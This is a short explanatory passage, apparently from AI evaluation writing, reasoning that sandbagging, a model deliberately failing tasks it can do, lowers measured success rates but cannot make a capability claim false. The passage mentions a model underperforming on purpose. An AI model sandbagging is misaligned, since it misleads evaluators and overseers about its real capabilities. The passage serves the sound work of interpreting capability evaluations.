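Sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails at a task it can do, doesn't undermine claims that the model has an ability. Unless the scoring is wrong, a model can't succeed at a task it is unable to do. If it sandbags in only some runs, its measured success rate is too low, so a claim that the rate is above 10% is still true.
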